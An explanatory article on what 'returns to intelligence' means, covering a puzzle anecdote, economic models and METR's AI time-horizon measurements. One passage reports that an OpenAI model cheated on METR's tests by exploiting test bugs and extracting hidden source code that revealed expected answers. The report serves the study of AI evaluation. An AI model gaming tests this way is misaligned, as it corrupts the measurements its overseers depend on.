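# Returns to intelligence: what the phrase means and what counts as evidence of it

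## A cube puzzle and a disputed phrase

"Returns to intelligence" means what a person, a firm or a society gains from having more intelligence. The phrase comes from economics, where a return is the gain from having more of some input, such as land or labour. It appears in technology forecasts, in studies of pay and careers, and in arguments about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. Intelligence here means a person's or machine's ability to solve problems in many domains. People who use the phrase differ over what counts as the gain and seldom say which gain they mean, so two people arguing about whether the returns are large may be counting different things.

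*Returns to intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, tells a story about a wooden puzzle. Some readers enjoyed the story but could not see what it had to do with the title.

### The puzzle

The puzzle is a harder relative of the Soma Cube, which Piet Hein invented in the 1930s. Soma has seven pieces, six made of four unit cubes and one made of three, that fit together into a 3×3×3 cube. Brandeis University's *Soma Cube* page rates it as relatively easy, with many solutions. A student at MIT in the 1970s found it too easy and set out to design a harder puzzle.

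He had noticed that people struggle with chirality. An object is chiral if no rotation will turn it into its mirror image. A left-hand glove, for example, stays a left-hand glove however you turn it. Soma has one pair of mirror-image pieces, according to the catalogue of the puzzle-solving program Puzzler. The student made his puzzle almost entirely from such pairs. Five unit cubes joined face to face make a pentacube, and exactly six pentacubes come in left-handed and right-handed versions. None of these twelve pieces is flat, because a player can turn a flat piece over to get its mirror image. Together they contain 60 unit cubes, four fewer than a 4×4×4 cube needs. He filled the gap with two dominoes, each made of two joined cubes, because he thought four single cubes, which fit into any hole, would make the puzzle too easy.

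Counting the positions of a single piece gives a sense of the puzzle's difficulty. One of the twelve is a row of three cubes, with a fourth stuck to the side of an end cube and a fifth stuck to the middle one, at right angles to the fourth. A player can turn this piece 24 ways, and in each orientation it fits into the big cube in 18 places. That gives 432 positions for one piece out of fourteen, and nearly every way of placing the others will clash with it or leave a hole that no piece can fill.

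The designer cut the pieces out of wood and worked on them for some time but made no progress. He left them overnight in the graduate students' lounge and found the cube solved the next morning. His son, Peter Schmidt-Nielsen, grew up with the puzzle and never solved it. The post presents Schmidt-Nielsen as very clever. He applied to MIT's undergraduate and graduate programmes at the same time and got into both. He also once broke Meow Hash, a scheme for reducing a file to a short fingerprint, for fun, though he was not a security specialist.

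Schmidt-Nielsen was telling this story to friends when one of them, Drake Thomas, said something like "I think I can probably solve this puzzle in my head." Thomas lay down on a couch and stared into space for two hours, then went to bed. The next morning he stared into space for another hour, took a pen and paper, and wrote down a solution. Nobody had a copy of the puzzle, so the friends 3D-printed one and found that the solution was correct.

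At a table, a wooden piece stays where the player puts it and cannot go where another piece already sits, so the player has much less to remember and little to check. Thomas had to do all the remembering and checking in his head. In *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025) use the Soma Cube to connect the computational difficulty of a puzzle with the strategies people use to solve it, and they treat the mechanisms of intelligence as ways of making a task less difficult. If that is right, the interesting part of Thomas's three hours is how he reduced the search enough to do it mentally, but the post records only the answer.

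Its conclusion is that unassisted human brains differ enormously in what they can accomplish and that, since brains are "squishy meat sacks", better things are possible.

### The readers' objections

One reader asked how "solving an inconsequential puzzle in the most inefficient way possible" could show returns to intelligence. The complaint is fair, since somebody in a student lounge had got the same result with wooden pieces in a night at most, and nobody needed the result. The same reader suggested that the title could be true if "returns" might mean an expansion of what a person can do, much as being able to lift a 400-pound weight is a return to muscle mass. On this reading, the feat only has to be something the person could not otherwise have done, even if it isn't useful.

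Another reader accepted the story as evidence that people vary a great deal in cognitive ability, but not of anything further. The reader argued that how ability leads to strategically important outcomes is a separate question, which a puzzle alone cannot settle. The post's author agreed, describing the story as an intuition pump (the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a story built to draw out a particular intuition) meant only to convey that people's abilities differ widely. The author thought it would be hard to show in one convincing example that these differences also matter for what people achieve.

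This concession is larger than its friendly tone makes it seem, because most people who know some economics take "returns" to mean exactly the part the author agreed to leave out.

Other readers doubted even the part that remained. One thought Thomas seemed better than Schmidt-Nielsen at rotating shapes but not smarter in general, in which case the story tells us less about general intelligence. Another recalled walks with a girlfriend and a roommate on which all three played chess against each other without a board, two games each at once. This had stopped seeming impressive, because strong chess players can normally do it and gain the ability by playing a lot of chess. A third tried the puzzle but misremembered one of the chiral pieces as symmetrical, and solved that version, which was probably easier. This reader disliked how such stories make it seem that only one unique mind could manage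 a feat, when knowing that somebody has done it ought to encourage others to try.

One commenter addressed outcomes directly, arguing that smart people already exist who could work on the problems smarter AI is often said to solve, if society wanted them to. According to the commenter, the hard part is telling them apart from fake experts. Economists often make arguments of this form, in which one input is available but something else is scarce.

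### Some vocabulary from economics

A bakery can illustrate the terms. Its inputs are bakers, ovens and flour, and its output is bread. With one oven, one baker who also runs the till makes 60 loaves in a morning. Two bakers make 140, because one can stay by the oven, and three make 170. A fourth adds nothing, because the oven is already full all morning.

The marginal return to bakers is the extra bread from one more baker while everything else stays the same. Here the four bakers add 60, 80, 30 and 0 loaves in turn. The bakery has diminishing returns from the third baker onwards, because each new baker adds less than the one before. The third baker still adds 30 loaves, though, and people often go from "diminishing" to "negligible" without noticing.

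If the owner buys a second oven, the fourth baker, who was useless with only one, might add 60 loaves a day. Bakers and ovens are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. When the bakery had only one oven, that oven was a bottleneck, a scarce complement that limits output no matter how much there is of the other inputs.

Let Y be output, I the input in question and K the other inputs, with Y = f(I, K). The marginal return to I is f(I + 1, K) − f(I, K). Returns diminish where this difference shrinks as I grows. K is a complement to I where the difference increases as K grows.

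Diminishing returns are usual but not universal. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, begins his LessWrong essay *Increasing marginal returns to effort are common* with the familiar rule that 20% of the effort can produce 80% of the benefit. Under that rule, a unit of effort in the first 20% produces sixteen times as much benefit as a later unit. He then argues that much of his organisation's work follows the opposite pattern, with later effort producing more than earlier effort. The bakery's returns also increased briefly, when the second baker arrived.

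Returns to intelligence, as opposed to returns to bakers, are what a bakery gains when its bakers become smarter but the number of bakers and ovens stays the same. Smarter bakers might find a schedule that wastes no oven time, or a recipe that sells better, but they can't make dough rise in a minute. How much bread the extra intelligence is worth depends on how much of the morning went to problems that thinking can solve.

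Intelligence, unlike the number of bakers, has no natural unit. IQ scores come from ranking people against each other and fitting the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the step from 100 to 115 may not be the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145. The shape of a returns curve depends on the scale used for intelligence. If output grows with the square root of some measure of intelligence, returns diminish on that measure, but they are constant if the square root itself is the measure, which is just as legitimate if the original scale was arbitrary. A claim that intelligence has diminishing returns is therefore incomplete without a scale. A comparison between two particular people or machines doing the same job with the same tools avoids this problem.

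The vocabulary also helps with a current dispute about AI. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, contrasts two explanations of why AI's economic effect has so far been slower than some people expected. One is that bottlenecks, such as governance, are slowing it. The other, which the newsletter calls more radical and links to the AI researcher François Chollet, is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. These explanations overlap, because bottlenecks are one cause of diminishing returns, as when the fourth baker added nothing because of the oven. The radical view is a separate claim only if it means that extra intelligence would add less and less even with plenty of everything else.

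### Four things people count as the gain

People who speak of returns to intelligence usually have one of these in mind:

- More feats. A more intelligent agent can do things that a less intelligent one cannot, whatever those things are worth, and this is the sense that the puzzled reader proposed for the cube.
- More output: the extra bread, software or medicine that comes from raising intelligence while the other inputs stay fixed.
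- More personal reward, meaning the pay, position and achievements that go to more intelligent people, some of which they may win at other people's expense.
- More intelligence. An intelligent agent can work on making itself, or its successors, more intelligent still.

The cube story fits the first of these well and the rest badly. It shows one more feat, if the feat is solving the puzzle without touching it. Nobody's output increased, unless a 3D-printed toy counts. Thomas gained some admiration, and he was presumably no smarter on the second morning than on the first. So the reader who found the title baffling and the author who chose it could both be right about the story.

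The senses can differ in other ways too. A trader who reads the news a second faster than everyone else may earn a fortune while adding very little to what the economy produces, and a researcher who finds a cure that no one else could find may earn only a modest salary for it.

### Intelligence as an input and as a product

In all four senses, intelligence is the input, and the question is what follows when somebody has more of it. A good deal of similar-sounding writing is about intelligence as the output, and how much of it a given amount of money, computing power or work will produce. A clear example is the LessWrong question *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?*, which concerns the marginal returns on "cognitive investment" (computing resources, human intellectual labour and general economic resources) at the human level and just beyond it. Its author finds it baffling that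 many people expect those returns to hold up, or to decline only gently. Somebody could fully share this view about how hard intelligence is to make and still think that a little more of it would be worth a great deal.

The two quantities multiply. If S is spending, the gain in output from a little more spending is

dY/dS = (dY/dI) × (dI/dS),

the usefulness of extra intelligence times the amount of it that the spending buys. Suppose a laboratory doubles its budget and gets a system that is only slightly better, but the slight improvement is enough to design a drug that the old system could not. The spending bought little intelligence and the intelligence was worth a lot. Or suppose intelligence becomes very cheap, and every drug that it designs then waits years for a clinical trial. Spending now buys plenty of intelligence, and for the time being the extra intelligence produces few new medicines.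 Someone who looks only at the budget and the number of drugs cannot tell which of the two factors is responsible, and evidence about one is routinely offered as evidence about the other.

Intelligence is both input and product when it is used to make more intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the gain from this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treats it as the key issue in the old idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine builds a smarter machine, which builds a smarter one again. The investment can be more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These yield cognitive labour, which goes into producing larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds. Ordinary spending on intelligence can stop after one round, with the product used to make drugs or bread, but in Yudkowsky's case the product of each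 round is an input to the next, so a modest difference in the return per round can decide whether the process dies away or keeps growing.

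## Returns as a larger set of things an agent can do

The reader who compared the cube with a 400-pound weight was counting the gain in feats. This means looking at an agent's capability frontier, the boundary between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't. Counting the gain this way is the frontier sense of "returns", and counting it in output is the output sense.

The frontier sense suits all-or-nothing tasks, though it may look odd to an economist. Somebody who has placed thirteen of the cube's fourteen pieces may still be far from solving it, because the last hole may have the wrong shape and fixing it may mean taking most of the cube apart. Similarly, a proof with a gap that nobody can fill doesn't prove its theorem. When an agent manages such a task for the first time, the improvement can't be expressed as a percentage, because the old output was zero. It is more natural to say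 that the agent can now do something it couldn't do before. Adding more people doesn't always make up for a lack of ability on these tasks either, since a hundred people who each fail to follow an argument won't come to understand it by voting.

Small differences in reliability tend to matter a lot in long tasks, even when each step is easy. Lewis (2026) points out in the essay *General capability* that a task magnifies these differences when every step must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will almost never finish a hundred-step task. At 99% it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice in single steps, but it turns an unreliable agent into a fairly dependable one.

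### A threshold model

The simplest model gives each agent one number, its ability A, and each task one number, its difficulty d, on the same scale. The agent can do every task with d ≤ A and no others. Let f(d) be the density of tasks, meaning how many tasks there are per unit of difficulty around d. The number of tasks within the agent's reach is

N(A) = ∫₀ᴬ f(d) dd.

If A rises by a small amount ΔA, the agent gains the tasks whose difficulty lies between A and A + ΔA. There are about f(A)·ΔA of them, so the set of possible tasks grows at the rate

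dN/dA = f(A).

Now let v(d) be the value of a task of difficulty d. The total value within reach, and its rate of growth, are

V(A) = ∫₀ᴬ v(d)·f(d) dd and dV/dA = v(A)·f(A).

The two rates differ only by the weight v(A). The frontier sense weights every task equally, and the output sense weights each by its worth, so a worthless puzzle adds one to N and nothing to V. V(A) is what the tasks would be worth if the agent did each once. An agent with no time, tools or customers would collect none of that value, so V matches the output sense only when the agent is limited by ability alone.

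A hypothetical radio repairer has ten possible jobs. Four have difficulty 1 and earn $10 each. Three have difficulty 2 and earn $20 each. One, deciphering the private shorthand in a dead engineer's notebook, has difficulty 3 and earns nothing. The last two have difficulty 4 and earn $50 each.

| Ability rises from | Jobs gained | Value gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | $40 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | $60 |
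| 2 to 3 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 to 4 | 2 | $100 |

The second step brings fewer jobs than the first but more money, so returns at that point are diminishing if we count jobs and increasing if we count dollars.

Suppose next that the notebook explains how to fix a rare transmitter, a repair worth $200. The repair has difficulty 2, but nobody can start it without reading the notebook, so a repairer of ability 2 can't do it. At ability 3, the repairer gains both the worthless deciphering job and the $200 repair, but the formula gives a gain of zero because it counts only the value of tasks at difficulty 3. Assigning each task the difficulty of the hardest task required to complete it, including any prerequisites, corrects this. The transmitter repair then counts as a task of difficulty 3, and the third step in the table adds two jobs and $200.

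This is the best reason to take worthless feats seriously. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages, and anyone who judged each theorem by its uses at the time would have considered most of the subject worthless. But the argument depends on the feat leading to something people want, as the study of prime numbers eventually did and the cube so far has not.

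The other ingredient, the density f, can vary with A. The post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* describes a puzzle. In machine learning, making a model several times larger reduces its prediction error only a little. Human brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two, so if the same pattern held, people would all be about equally able, yet they differ enormously in what they can do. One answer in the post is that tasks may be very dense near the human level (f(A) is large around A = human), so that a tiny improvement in prediction makes a great many more of them possible.

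The same post suggests that tasks may look dense near the human level because of how people choose them. People measure intelligence with tasks on which people vary, and leave out the vast number that almost everyone can do or that no human could ever do. The author thinks this explains some of the apparent spread but not all of it, because the tasks that separate people include some as useful as making technological advances. That is a fair point about the value of those tasks, but it does little to show that tasks are in fact denser near the human level. Showing that would require a list of tasks compiled without regard to what humans find hard, and it isn't clear who would compile one.

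### From thresholds to odds

Real agents sometimes fail at things they can usually do, and now and then they succeed at things they usually can't. Item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams, replaces the threshold with a curve:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(A − d))).

An agent whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. The number s, the task's discrimination, sets how sharply success depends on ability. With s = 1, an agent succeeds 73% of the time when it is one unit above the task, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. With s = 5, a lead of one unit gives 99%, and as s grows without limit the curve turns back into the threshold. Elo ratings in chess use a version of this equation, in which a lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning whatever the two ratings are. Lewis notes that an exam question corresponds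 to the opponent.

In this version, extra ability raises the chance of success on every task, but it helps most on tasks whose difficulty d is close to the agent's ability A, because the slope of the curve is s·P·(1 − P), which is largest at P = ½. The frontier becomes a band of tasks that the agent sometimes completes, and the success rate that counts as "can do" depends on what the task is for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it makes almost no errors, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative.

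Whether an agent can do a task also depends on whether anyone can check the answer. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a problem has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty independent attempts. If checking is easy, as it is with a wooden cube that either closes up or doesn't, the agent can for practical purposes do the task. It can't if nobody can tell the right answers, on average two of the twenty, from the wrong ones.

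### Knowledge hierarchies

Economists have used a threshold model of this kind for about 25 years, though theirs concerns knowledge, which people can acquire, rather than intelligence. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) asks who in a firm should learn what when it is hard to match problems with people who can solve them. He concludes that production workers should learn to solve the easiest or most common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who learn to solve the rarer and harder ones.

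The arithmetic of a two-layer team shows why a higher limit can be worth more to a firm than to its owner working alone. Let F(A) be the share of problems with difficulty up to A. Each worker meets one problem a day, solves it if its difficulty is at most A_w, and otherwise refers it to a solver with the higher limit A_s. Each referral takes up a fraction h of the solver's day, whether or not the solver turns out to know the answer. One solver can then serve

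n = 1/(h·(1 − F(A_w)))

workers, and the team solves n·F(A_s) problems a day.

Suppose each worker faces one problem a day, can solve 80% of them, and refers the rest to a solver, who spends a quarter of a day on each. One solver can then serve 20 workers. If the solver improves from being able to solve 90% of all problems to 95%, the team solves 19 problems a day instead of 18, because the solver can now handle some that nobody on the team could solve before. A solver working alone on one problem a day would gain only a twentieth of a problem from the same improvement, so the team multiplies the gain by twenty. If the workers instead improve from 80% to 90%, with the solver still at 95%, the same share of problems gets solved, but referrals halve, which frees enough of the solver's time to serve 40 workers.

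Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, model people who differ in skill and choose how much to learn. Less skilled people can ask others for directions, so they learn less than they would alone. More skilled people can spread their knowledge over large teams, so they have reason to learn more. The same rise in the limit is therefore worth most to someone already near the top of a hierarchy. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted the model to the earnings and organisation of lawyers in the United States. They estimated that working in hierarchies raises the lawyers' output by at least 30%, and they say the mechanism amplifies the effect of differences in skill on differences in earnings. The 30% measures the return to organising problem-solvers, not how much a cleverer lawyer would add.

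*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, adds AI to this model by treating computing power as a supply of artificial agents that all have the same limit. The results depend on what those agents can do. If they can work autonomously, they can take on routine work as well as answer questions, and the most knowledgeable people gain most because they get cheap workers whose hard cases they can handle. If the agents can only advise, the least knowledgeable people gain most because they get cheap help with problems beyond their own limit. Total output is higher with autonomous agents. So even in a model where ability is a single number, predicting who will benefit requires knowing what the agents can do as well as how far the limit has moved.

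The single number is a strong assumption because it implies that whoever has the higher limit can do everything the other can and more. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), Ide and Talamàs drop it and let knowledge have several dimensions. The agents then can't be ranked, since a human and a machine may each solve problems the other can't, and an organisation can gain by combining what they know. The reader who doubted that Thomas was smarter overall than Schmidt-Nielsen had the same possibility in mind. With several dimensions, the frontier can also move far out in one without moving in the others. Lewis adds that people call AI's abilities uneven only because they take the human profile as the standard, and imagines a bat scientist who finds humans astonishing at vision and atrocious at sonar.

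### What is one task?

Measuring returns in the frontier sense means counting the tasks an agent can do, which requires a rule for what counts as one task. Solving the cube with wooden pieces, solving it in the head, solving it in the head in under two hours, and solving it in the head while walking could count as four tasks or as one. Without a rule, someone can make the returns look as large as they like by splitting tasks, or very small by combining them.

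METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, needs such a rule for its measurements. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching a ten-million-word text for particular facts doesn't count as a long task either, because many people could divide the text among themselves. Debugging a complicated system does count as a long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

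The rule stops the easiest kind of inflation, but it leaves open which tasks go on the list. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it said the work had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks on which one wants to measure performance. That distribution is f(d), which looks like a fact about the world in the model but is chosen by a committee in practice.

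Even after the tasks are chosen, ability has no natural unit. If every question had the same discrimination s, a unit could be defined as the amount of ability that multiplies the odds of success by a given factor on every question, but real questions vary in discrimination. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one score by fitting a curve like the one above, and Lewis argues that the spacing between models on the index comes from the choice of curve. The index's makers also tried a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did.

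Test results are even less informative under the pure threshold model, in which an agent always succeeds up to its limit and always fails beyond it. They only rank agents: one that passes the ten easiest items is better than one that passes nine, but the results don't show how much harder the tenth item is than the ninth. They therefore can't be used to estimate the derivative f(A), which is supposed to be the return to ability in the frontier sense. Two particular agents can still be compared, because that requires only the list of tasks that one can do and the other can't.

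A scale that perfectly measures how well someone answers questions might still be the wrong one to use. Lewis observes that if one pupil answers six out of ten questions correctly and another answers four, the first pupil's score is 50% higher, but that pupil isn't 50% better at maths.

### Human working time as the unit

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, and the model usually takes much less time than a person on tasks that it completes.

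For most tasks, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. The curve, as Lewis shows, is the one from test theory in other clothes:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(log h − log t))),

where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's horizon. Difficulty d has become log t, ability A has become log h, and α does the work of s. A unit of ability is now a fixed multiple of human working time, such as a doubling, which at least means something outside the test.

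By this measure progress has been very fast. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in 2025, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at 30 seconds, GPT-4 at 4 minutes, o1 at 40 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called this much too conservative.

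The newest figures are the least reliable. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66. METR warns on its website that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. For example, it exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Metavert gives the resulting horizons as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The counting problem arises here too, since the estimate varies by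 a factor of more than twenty depending on what counts as doing the task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

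### Does the clock measure ability?

Lewis's main objection is that a horizon in hours is a poor scale of ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability is proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained between them are a bigger advance than the 293 gained from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly nine from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5. Both scales put the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the data which has the right spacing.

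Lewis leans towards measuring ability by the logarithm of the time horizon. He suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability, so exponential growth in horizons may reflect steady growth in ability. He would need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly, but few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own staff were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks drawn from maintaining METR's code, so a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a staff member about half an hour.

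Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls it a flawed premise to measure their difficulty by human time. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, partly support this objection. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully captured difficulty, GPT-5 should have had middling odds on nearly all of them. The smooth curve partly comes from sharp thresholds between tasks GPT-5 can and can't do, which are out of order when tasks are ranked by human time. This weakens the case for human time as a unit of difficulty but supports the frontier sense of returns, because GPT-5 either could or couldn't do most tasks of this length.

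The fitted curve can also give a lower score to an agent that does strictly more, which should not happen with any measure of how much an agent can do. If one edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. The failures on short tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people timed on them were a small and biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and says that a horizon describes what a newcomer to a project could do rather than what an experienced employee could do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing figures from inside AI companies, that the benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that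 AI can handle.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports Naam on the agents' level of performance, though it also shows fast improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A 50% horizon on this work would be around two or three hours, well below the 11 hours that GPT-5.6 Sol got on METR's tasks under the strictest scoring.

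The same figures suggest that length is a weak guide to difficulty at OpenAI. Doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points. The kind of work made far more difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. On the test-theory curve, that gap is as large as the effect of about five doublings in length. Length may account for some of the gap if the monitoring tasks were shorter, but they would have to be about a thirtieth as long to account for all of it.

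Lewis concludes that money may be the least bad measure. The amount people will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. In the threshold model, this means measuring the gain in V directly, without estimating A or f.

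## Returns as extra output when other inputs stay fixed

The threshold model's V is what an agent could collect if ability were its only limit, but other things usually limit it too. A chemist who has thought of a better drug still needs a laboratory, test animals, volunteers and several years before the drug can cure anyone. In the output sense, "returns" means the extra output a smarter agent produces while those other inputs stay fixed.

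Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies this idea to AI in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots helps little once it has run out of planes. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way and asking, for each task, how much being smarter would help and how soon.

The essay is about what Amodei calls powerful AI: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei doubts that such a system would transform the world within days, and also doubts that it would add very little. How much it adds depends on what else each task requires, and Amodei guesses at five limits:

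- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take their own time, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and smarter physicists would have the same measurements.
- Intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead.
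- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

The comparison with pilots is slightly misleading, because a pilot can't do much about a shortage of planes, whereas a smarter engineer might design one that is cheaper to build. Amodei argues that intelligence might at first make little difference to a shortage of data, but could later help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Over time it gets around more and more of these limits, but never physical laws.

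In the bakery's notation, with I for intelligence and K for everything else, the short-run return is ∂f/∂I. If extra intelligence eventually produces more of the other inputs, the long-run return is

dY/dI = ∂f/∂I + (∂f/∂K)·(dK/dI).

The second term is zero when the smarter agent arrives, but may later become larger than the first. Two people who agree about every bottleneck can therefore still disagree about the returns because they are considering different periods, such as the next year and the next thirty years.

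Clinical trials are an example of a limit that can loosen. Amodei argues that much of their slowness comes from the drugs, not only from human constraints. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that obviously worked would need less testing, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. If he is right, better drug design would also shorten the trials.

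Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make the major discoveries in biology arrive at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Amodei supports this guess with the history of discoveries such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. The tenfold speedup wouldn't be purely a return to intelligence, because millions of fast copies of the AI would give biology far more researchers as well as smarter ones.

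### A formula for research

The economist Benjamin Jones borrowed Amodei's phrase and built a model around it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks, such as choosing a question, running experiments and analysing the results. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. If r(j) is the amount of task j that gets done, the rate of progress is proportional to

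R = [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

This is a kind of average over the tasks, and θ sets which kind. At θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, in which a lot of one task makes up for very little of another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the right average for speeds over equal distances. Suppose you walk two miles at 3 miles an hour. If a teleporter covered the first mile instantly, your average speed for the trip would rise only to 6 miles an hour, because the second mile would still take 20 minutes. The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks matter, so θ measures how strong the bottlenecks are.

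A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget, pays fixed prices for people and machines, and divides its money so as to make the fastest progress. Let s be the share that it spends on machines. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − (1 − λ^(−b))·s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

Jones often uses θ = −1, which makes b = ½, and s = ⅓, because official statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending. With these values, machines that are ten times as productive multiply the rate of progress by (1 − ⅓(1 − 10^(−½)))^(−2) ≈ 1.68, an increase of 68%. Machines a hundred times as productive roughly double the rate, and infinitely productive machines multiply it by only 2.25.

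The ceiling of 2.25, beyond which better machines make no difference, is the product of two gains of 1.5. With θ = −1, the machine tasks take up a third of the budget and cause a third of the delay. If they become free and instantaneous, the delay falls to two thirds of what it was, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on machines to the people doing everything else, who then get 1.5 times as much funding.

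A 1% gain in machine productivity speeds up progress by s%, or about a third of 1%. The speedup from each further 1% gain shrinks as the machines improve.

Even these figures may overstate AI's effect, because much of laboratories' non-staff spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, while the other half do not change, the ceiling falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

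A 1.44-fold speedup from infinite intelligence would be an enormous change if it lasted. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year, which has transformed living standards since 1870, with 2.6%, which happens to be 1.44 times as fast. After 150 years, the slower rate multiplies living standards by about 15 and the faster one by about 50. The faster rate might be hard to sustain, though. Jones's formulas describe the initial jump in progress, and he cites evidence that the lasting effect would be smaller for economic growth and computer chips.

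### Why the range of tasks matters so much

The calculation so far assumes that machines get better at a fixed list of tasks. Suppose that AI also takes over some of the tasks people do now, leaving people with a share u of those tasks. The maximum speedup in progress, reached with infinitely productive machines, is then a factor of (u·(1 − s))^(−1/b), which is (2u/3)^(−2) for the values above. If AI takes over 25% of the human tasks, u is 0.75 and the maximum is 4. If it takes over 90%, the maximum is 225.

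Jones's full formula also covers machines that are less than infinitely good. The table applies it to a laboratory where machines initially do half of all tasks for a third of the money, with θ = −1.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as before | Ten times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
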